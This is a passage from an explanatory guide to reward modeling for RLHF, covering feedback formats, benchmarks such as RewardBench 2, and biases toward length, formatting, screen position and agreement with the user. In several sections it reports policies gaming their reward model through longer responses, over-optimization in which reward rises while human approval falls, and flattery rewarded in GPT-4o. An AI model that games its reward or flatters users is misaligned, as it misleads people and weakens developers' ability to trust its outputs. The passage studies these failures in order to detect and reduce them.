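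The timing of a correction also provides information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections of robot motion by 120 people and derived two sets of preference pairs. In one set, the corrected path is preferred to the path the robot had planned. The other set uses only the motion before the person stepped in. One version of this set assumes the motion was getting steadily worse, so each moment is preferred to the next. Another assumes the motion improved to a peak before getting worse.

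Pairs from the corrected paths were especially useful for working out the person's goal, and pairs from the earlier motion for predicting when people would step in. Training a separate model on each set and combining the models' results worked well for both tasks, even for people who were not in the training data. A chatbot's stop button might provide similar evidence, although a user who stops a response may have read enough.

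### A reliability parameter for each format

When every format is modeled as a choice, the joint training loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of all the labels, each calculated with the reliability parameter for its format.

Assuming the same reliability for every format can distort the reward. Suppose A and B differ in the height, B and C differ in the year, and each fact is worth one point. Annotators compare A with B in a format with a reliability of 0.5, and B with C in one with a reliability of 1. They prefer A to B 62% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. If the developers assume a reliability of 1 for both formats, the fitted reward gaps are 0.5 and 1, so the reward model gives the year twice as much weight as the height.

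With the correct values, both gaps are 1. To estimate these values, developers have to fix one format's reliability, usually at 1, just as they must fix the scale when they estimate annotators' reliabilities. They also need some responses that annotators have judged in both formats, or some other link between the formats.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates reliability with a calibration task. Researchers tell people which reward to aim for, collect feedback in each format and find the value of β that makes the feedback most probable. For text, a developer could tell annotators to give one point per correct fact, then check how closely their comparisons and scores follow that rule. But annotators may be more or less careful when they apply their own standards.

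Overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it in their simulations. Suppose A is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than B, and an annotator picks B by mistake. With an assumed reliability of 1, the probability that A is better falls from 50% to 27%. With a reliability of 10, it falls to about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake is treated as almost conclusive. With a reliability of 0.1, it falls only to 47.5%, and later labels can easily correct the mistake.

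The best format also depends on how reliable people are. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which people show the robot what to do, were most informative when people made few mistakes. When people were very unreliable, comparisons were more informative, even with the same β for both formats. Someone who acts almost at random can do many uninformative things in a demonstration, but a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative. By the same logic, a careless annotator may do less damage choosing between two answers than rewriting one.

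The researchers also tested their method with seven people, who guided an agent through a simulated grid with slippery controls. Estimating the reliability of each format improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the system chose which format to ask for next. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately made the demonstrations hard, so the results are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in ordinary annotation.

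A reliability parameter describes random mistakes better than systematic ones. In simulations, fitting it helped when people were shortsighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting it would presumably not correct a shared preference for long answers either, because annotators with that bias can be perfectly consistent.

### Experiments with mixed feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six formats in ten simulated control tasks, including walking robots and highway driving. A program generated all the feedback from the known true reward or from expert agents:

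- scores from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a reward to a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

In each task, at least one other format matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up well when the researchers added noise, while scores and comparisons became much less accurate. It is less clear how people would provide descriptions, because the program produced them by sorting the situations into thousands of groups and calculating the average reward of each, which nobody could do by hand.

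Each format had about 10,000 labels, regardless of how much they would have cost to collect. A correction takes a person far longer than a score, so a different format might perform best if each had the same budget.

Metz and colleagues combined the formats by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the six predictions. In one running task, this worked as well as the best single format, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain reward models didn't reliably help. This is a weak result for mixing, since the combined model used six sets of labels. Early experiments suggested that a few well-chosen formats work better together than all six.

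Averaging finished models is only one way to mix formats. Fageot and colleagues train on scores and comparisons together by treating a score as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose position on the reward scale they learn from the data. For a thumbs rating, the idea is

P(thumbs-up for A) = σ(r(A) − threshold)

where the threshold is the reward of the imaginary item. If the threshold is 0.5, A gets a thumbs-up 82% of the time, B 62% and C 38%. Suppose the data contain a comparison that A wins against B, a thumbs-up for A and a thumbs-down for C. The total loss at the true scores is 0.313 + 0.201 + 0.474 = 0.989. The ratings show which responses are acceptable, and the comparison adds evidence about the gap between A and B. A graded score works the same way, except that it also measures how far the item is above or below the threshold. The method uses the same threshold for every item,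 although people may set a higher standard for some prompts than for others.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 100 items. When scores and comparisons cost the same and every item mattered equally, mixing brought no benefit, and comparisons alone had a slight edge. Mixing helped under a different set of conditions:

- Getting the best items right mattered most.
- A few items were far better or worse than the rest.
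- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a score.
- The scores came first and determined which items to compare, with a preference for those near the top.

In the most favorable case, using either format alone gave a correlation with the true scores of about 0.6, while mixing the two gave over 0.9. This correlation was weighted toward the best items. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

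This resembles reward modeling in that reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest rewards, so mistakes near the top do the most damage. But the experiment's budget would have covered 1,000 ratings per item, while a chatbot response rarely gets more than five. Some of the gain also comes from focusing comparisons on the best items, since the comparisons-only version chose its pairs at random. Even without the full model, developers can score every response cheaply and then pay for comparisons among those that scored well.

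### What perfect feedback can and can't reveal

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, leave human error aside and ask how far each format could narrow down the possible rewards. They prove that comparisons rule out strictly more rewards than corrections do, and also more than demonstrations or switching a robot off. The proof assumes that:

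- the teacher never makes a mistake
- the amount of feedback is unlimited
- the reward is a weighted sum of known features
- the teacher can compare any two paths, even from different starting points, while a corrected path must start where the original did

The theorem depends on the last assumption. If the teacher could compare only paths with the same starting point, comparisons and corrections would rule out exactly the same rewards under the paper's definitions. For a chatbot, the starting point is the prompt, and annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer comparisons to corrections for ordinary chatbot data.

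Comparisons can still have an advantage when annotators correct everything they find. Suppose the reward is y points for the right year plus h points for the right height. Correcting "1899, 330 m" to A shows that y is positive, and correcting B to A shows that h is positive. No full correction shows whether y or h is larger, but comparing "1899, 330 m" with B does, because each answer has one fact right. The paper also counts partial improvements as corrections, so an annotator could reveal the same thing by changing the worse of these two answers into the better one.

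The ranking of formats changes when there is little feedback. In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because one demonstration shows that a path is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison or a correction rules out only one ordering. This matches the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, where demonstrations worked best when people were reliable.

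Larian and colleagues also show that some gaps remain however much feedback the teacher gives in one environment. For example, if every answer in a dataset has the right year, no feedback format can show how much a wrong year matters. Their algorithm therefore first selects environments that test different parts of the reward and then selects the feedback. On grid worlds not used in training, the resulting reward led to perfect behavior with every format, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clearly worse behavior. The algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, and developers have no such teacher, but the result suggests that a varied set of prompts and responses may matter more than the format.

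### Matching the format to the task

The intended use of the reward model narrows the choice. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering training data, because developers can set a minimum score. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, where these were slightly more accurate. Fageot and colleagues recommend ratings for covering many items quickly and comparisons for separating the best ones.

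Budget also affects the choice, because corrections take about five times as long as error marks. They make most sense when the developers also need the rewritten text. The table combines these considerations with annotators' skills and the evidence on each format. No study has tested all of the table's recommendations against one another, so a developer should try two formats on a few hundred responses before paying for the rest of the annotations.

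| Task | Budget | Annotators | Format to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users dislike | Very small | Product users | Thumbs ratings, as a supplement to other feedback |
| General chatbot responses | Small | Crowd workers | Comparisons with a tie option |
| General chatbot responses | Medium | Trained annotators | Scores for both responses, then a graded comparison |
| Filtering out bad training data | Medium | Trained annotators | Scores with written anchors and a calibration set |
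| Choosing among many good responses | Medium | Trained annotators | Quick scores for all, then comparisons of the best |
| Several short responses to each prompt | Medium | Trained annotators | Rankings of three to five |
| Factual errors in long answers | Medium | Careful readers with access to sources | Error marks on sentences, plus a check for missing information |
| Mathematical solutions | Large | People with mathematical training | A mark on the first wrong step |
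| Translation or professional writing | Large | Translators or writers | Corrections, with scores before and after |
| Questions of taste or values | Large | A representative panel | Comparisons that record who made each choice |

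## Testing the reward model and tracing its faults to the data

Developers can test a reward model on human labels held out of training, on a public benchmark, and by using it to choose responses or train a policy. Each test takes more work than the one before. The easier tests are useful only if their results predict whether people will like the trained policy's responses.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

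The simplest test is to set some comparisons aside before training and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. All the comparisons for one prompt should go on the same side of the split, because a model trained on A over B and B over C can already rank A over C.

Even a perfect reward model won't agree with 100% of the labels, because some labels are wrong. Suppose two annotators each independently match the true preference on 80% of pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A perfect model would score 80% against either annotator's labels, and a model that is right on 90% of pairs would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

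Developers don't know how often annotators are right, but they can estimate it from how often annotators agree:

ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 83.6%. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning project, adapts this calculation to three possible labels. Its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, so the ceiling is 83.9%. A model that matched a person's label 60.3% of the time was therefore right about 68.9% of the time.

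The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. If all the annotators agree on half the pairs and choose at random on the rest, agreement is 75% and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but no model can be expected to beat 75%. A bias that all the annotators share is a worse problem, because learning it raises the reward model's score.

When each pair has several labels, developers can also compare the model with a single annotator. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics, and the average designer agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time. A model can slightly beat that figure by learning the panel's typical taste. *TASTE* treats any score above 78% on this dataset as suspect, since it probably means that test data leaked into training or that the reference labels are wrong.

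### How RewardBench 2 works

Held-out accuracy depends on a project's own prompts and annotators, so it can't be compared across projects. Public benchmarks test every reward model on the same prompts. *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The best models eventually scored around 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

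*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished queries from real users, whereas the first version reused prompts from existing tests. The researchers also checked for overlap with 20 common chatbot benchmarks.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
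| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then by hand |
| Math | 183 | Solves the problem | Majority voting, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o with rubrics, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that was asked | By hand, but only the method of producing off-topic answers |
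| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | By hand |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones. In the Eiffel Tower example, it would pass only if it scored answer A above B, C and another wrong answer. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. The format alone could explain nearly half of that drop. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would score the right answer above all three wrong ones only 86% of the time if its errors were independent.

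The Ties questions have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow." Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Scores of 3.0 for "red", 2.6 for "green" and 1.0 for "brown" meet both conditions. If "green" scored 1.5, the order would still be right, but the gap between "red" and "green" (1.5) would exceed the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5).

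The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. It got 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. In June 2026, *Skill-RM*, which gives a language model judge a library of checklists and tools, reached 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra material for particular questions, such as reference answers. The same judge without the library scored 81.1%. Because some domains have so few prompts, the average has a standard error of about one point, so Skill-RM's lead over the 2025 model could be due to chance.

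Some papers report scores above 90% because they use an easier format. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits each set of four responses into three pairs and leaves out the Ties questions. GPT-5 scores 93.4% in that format, which isn't comparable with Skill-RM's 85.0%.

### Picking the best of many responses

The wrong answers in a benchmark may differ from those a policy writes. In a best-of-many test, a policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and researchers check whether that response is right.

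Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 responses per prompt on questions with checkable answers. They plotted how often the response a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates. With a good reward model, the curve keeps rising, but on a set of coding problems, many reward models' curves peaked and then fell.

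The test needs questions of medium difficulty. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. In choosing among ten answers to grade-school math problems, Skill-RM got 97.8% right and the judge without the library got 97.7%, while perfect choices would have got 97.9%.

RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model chooses among several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks. The quality of the models' choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor.

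### Training a policy

Benchmark scores are much worse at predicting how good a policy will be after training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some with higher scores produced much worse ones, because they were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself.

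In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the policy's answers earn an average reward of 1.5, and the reward model wrongly ranks C above B, scoring them 0.6 and 0.4. Training makes both rarer because they score below average, so their order hardly matters. But if the model scored C at 2.5, the policy would learn to write it. Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that doesn't count errors when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

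Some reward model errors even help training. If a policy often writes response B and almost never writes a better response A, it can get stuck on B, because B earns an above-average reward and comes up far more often. Scoring B too low avoids this. In one experiment, each response had to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both.

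Lai and colleagues found a more dramatic failure when they compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two had nearly identical scores on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. When RRM-32B picked the right response from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

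Counting only verdicts with sound reasons raised the correlation with policy performance from 0.22–0.38 to above 0.92. But the comparison covers only a few reward models, and the one that caused the collapse may account for much of the correlation. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

The type of reward model matters too. *RRC* (2026) used the same preference data to train two reward models, one that writes a judgment and one that outputs only a score. The model that writes judgments ranked responses much better, but its advantage largely disappeared when the two models supplied scores for reinforcement learning.

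The most direct way to test a reward model is to have people judge the policies trained with it. Frick and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce policies that did worse in the votes.

A developer can run a smaller version of this test. The judges should be people who did not label the training data, because those who did may share its biases. They should see new prompts, with responses from the old and new policies in random order. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a 55% win rate would barely show an improvement.

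### Finding the source of a bias

When a policy develops a bad habit, developers can look for its source in the labels by counting how often annotators preferred the response with that trait, ideally among pairs where both responses are equally correct. If the rate differs sharply between annotators or vendors, the instructions or one group's training may be at fault. If the rate is high everywhere, the preference is either widespread or built into the task.

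The fault most often suspected in a reward model is a preference for longer answers. Annotators reward detail, and they may take a long answer as a sign of effort without checking it. A baseline that always picks the longer response shows how much of a reward model's accuracy could come from length. If that baseline matches 62% of held-out labels and the reward model matches 65%, the model may have learned little besides a preference for length. On Frick and colleagues' questions with checkable answers, a baseline of this kind was right only 46% of the time, and 31% on code, so a model can't do well there by rewarding length.

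Developers can also pad a response with a true but useless sentence and see whether its reward rises. They should track response length during policy training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, found that a policy trained with a seven-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer responses. Length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

To reduce the bias in collection, developers can tell annotators when length should count and add pairs in which the better response is shorter. They can also correct for length in training:

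P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × (length of A − length of B))

Suppose annotators in effect add half a point for every 100 words, and B is 100 words longer than A. A then wins 62% of comparisons instead of 73%, and training with the plain loss would put A only 0.5 points ahead. The extra term can account for the missing half point during training, and the developers then leave it out when they score the policy's responses. This works only if length and quality vary separately in the data. If longer answers are better because they are more complete, the correction removes some of that advantage.

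### Formatting

Annotators like headings and bulleted lists partly because they make a response easier to skim. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better response is sympathetic and also happens to use bullets. A reward model that scores this response higher because of the bullets passes the test, but it will also score other responses higher for using bullets.

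*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that RM-Bench combines planted errors with changes of style to test whether a reward model scores substance above polish. The wrong response looks better in the hard pairs, and the correct response looks better in the easy ones.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reduced bias in a nine-billion-parameter reward model by adjusting its training data. The table compares the original and adjusted models with the best model in the paper's list.

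| Reward model | Easy pairs | Same style | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Adjusted data | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

With the original data, the model did worse than chance on hard pairs, so style outweighed correctness. The adjustment made it less dependent on style, so it also misjudged some easy pairs that style had helped it get right. It was hardly any better at recognizing errors when both responses had the same style. The Skywork model's scores show that a reward model of similar size can largely ignore style.

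When collecting comparisons, developers can show both responses as plain text or in the same layout, though this would be a mistake when users want a table. In training, they can add pairs with the same text in two formats and label them as ties.

### Position on the screen

If developers randomize and record the order of the responses, they can compare win rates by position to find out whether annotators favor the response they read last.

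An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot learn raters' preference for the second position. But if one chatbot always wrote the second response, the reward model will learn to favor that chatbot's style. Randomizing the order prevents this. If the order varied but some chatbots appeared in one position more often than the other, developers can add a constant for the second position to the Bradley-Terry formula, just as they would add a term for length.

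Reward models that read both responses together have a position bias of their own. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) therefore tests such models on each pair in both orders and averages the results. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 70% when it comes second. The average is 80%, but the 20-point difference is also worth reporting, because the average doesn't show it. During policy training, developers can also run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation.

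### Agreement with the user

People who judge answers to their own prompts may favor answers that agree with them, as ChatGPT users probably did with the flattering GPT-4o. But even a neutral annotator may find "You're right" more polite than a correction.

Changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the facts the same tests whether a reward model rewards agreement. In one version of the prompt, the user writes, "I think the Eiffel Tower is 230 m tall. Is that right?" In the other, the user writes 330 m. A sound reward model scores the response with 330 m higher both times. If the higher score instead follows the user's opinion, the model is rewarding agreement. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this problem when the same people wrote and judged the test prompts.

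A second person can judge the responses during collection, checking factual questions against a reliable source. Developers can also add training pairs like the two above, in which the correct response is preferred whatever the user believes. They should then check that the reward model hasn't started to favor responses that contradict the user, since the corrected refusals in WildReward's data had a similar side effect.

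### Over-optimization

Even a reward model that passes all these tests can fail later in training. With further training, the policy's reward keeps rising while people's approval of its responses levels off and then falls, a problem called over-optimization. Developers usually catch it by having people compare responses from several points in training. They then keep the version people like best, even if a later one scores higher on the reward model.

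Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to outdated labels. Annotators compared responses from the starting policy, but training moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in that data. The reward model overrates some of these responses, and training reinforces them because they receive the highest rewards.

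Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's responses doesn't solve this. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training fits it to common responses at the expense of rare ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of this kind.

This may also explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results better than training results, since a reward model that is reliable near the original policy can fail further from it. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence from the original policy of at most 1.8, while Ackermann and colleagues plot training runs that reach several dozen.

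### Reweighting old labels

The direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new responses, but that takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. Each comparison's loss is multiplied by

weight = (new probability of preferred × new probability of rejected) / (old probability of preferred × old probability of rejected)

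Suppose the starting policy wrote A, B and C with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%, and the trained policy writes them with probabilities 40%, 50% and 10%. A comparison of A and B gets a weight of (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.3) = 3.33, and a comparison of B and C gets 0.33. The reward model's training now focuses on the height, which the policy still gets wrong, and much less on the year.

For long responses, these ratios can become so large that a few comparisons would dominate the training. The researchers therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They train the policy in stages, retrain the reward model with new weights between stages, and measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

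The table shows how often the final policy's response beat a reference response, according to a larger reward model that stood in for people.

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
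| Pythia 1B, short chats | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chats | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chats. The 28-point gain in the second row is partly due to a weak baseline, since direct preference optimization reached 64.8% with the same policy. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Part of the improvement came from changing the reference point for the KL penalty, not from reweighting. In a separate run with the smallest policy, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the reference point raised this to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain may therefore have come from letting the policy move further, though each figure is from a single run. Lowering the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped,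 but less than the full method.

The researchers also tested a method that samples new responses from the policy and labels them automatically. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four tests, so new responses are not much use without good labels.

Their main experiments didn't include fresh human labels, which would have an advantage over reweighting when training makes a rare fault common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers contains an invented anecdote about Gustave Eiffel, and half of the trained policy's answers do. Among 10,000 old comparisons, only about 20 would set an answer with an anecdote against one without. Reweighting can make those 20 count for more, but it can't correct mistakes in their labels. Among 1,000 fresh comparisons, which would cost about $1,000 at a dollar per label, about 500 would be of this kind.

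Reweighting takes only computing time and no annotators, so it suits cases where the policy starts writing familiar kinds of response more or less often. If the policy starts writing new kinds of response, the developer needs new labels. A developer who receives labels in weekly batches could reweight the old comparisons between deliveries and use each new batch to cover the responses that have changed most.
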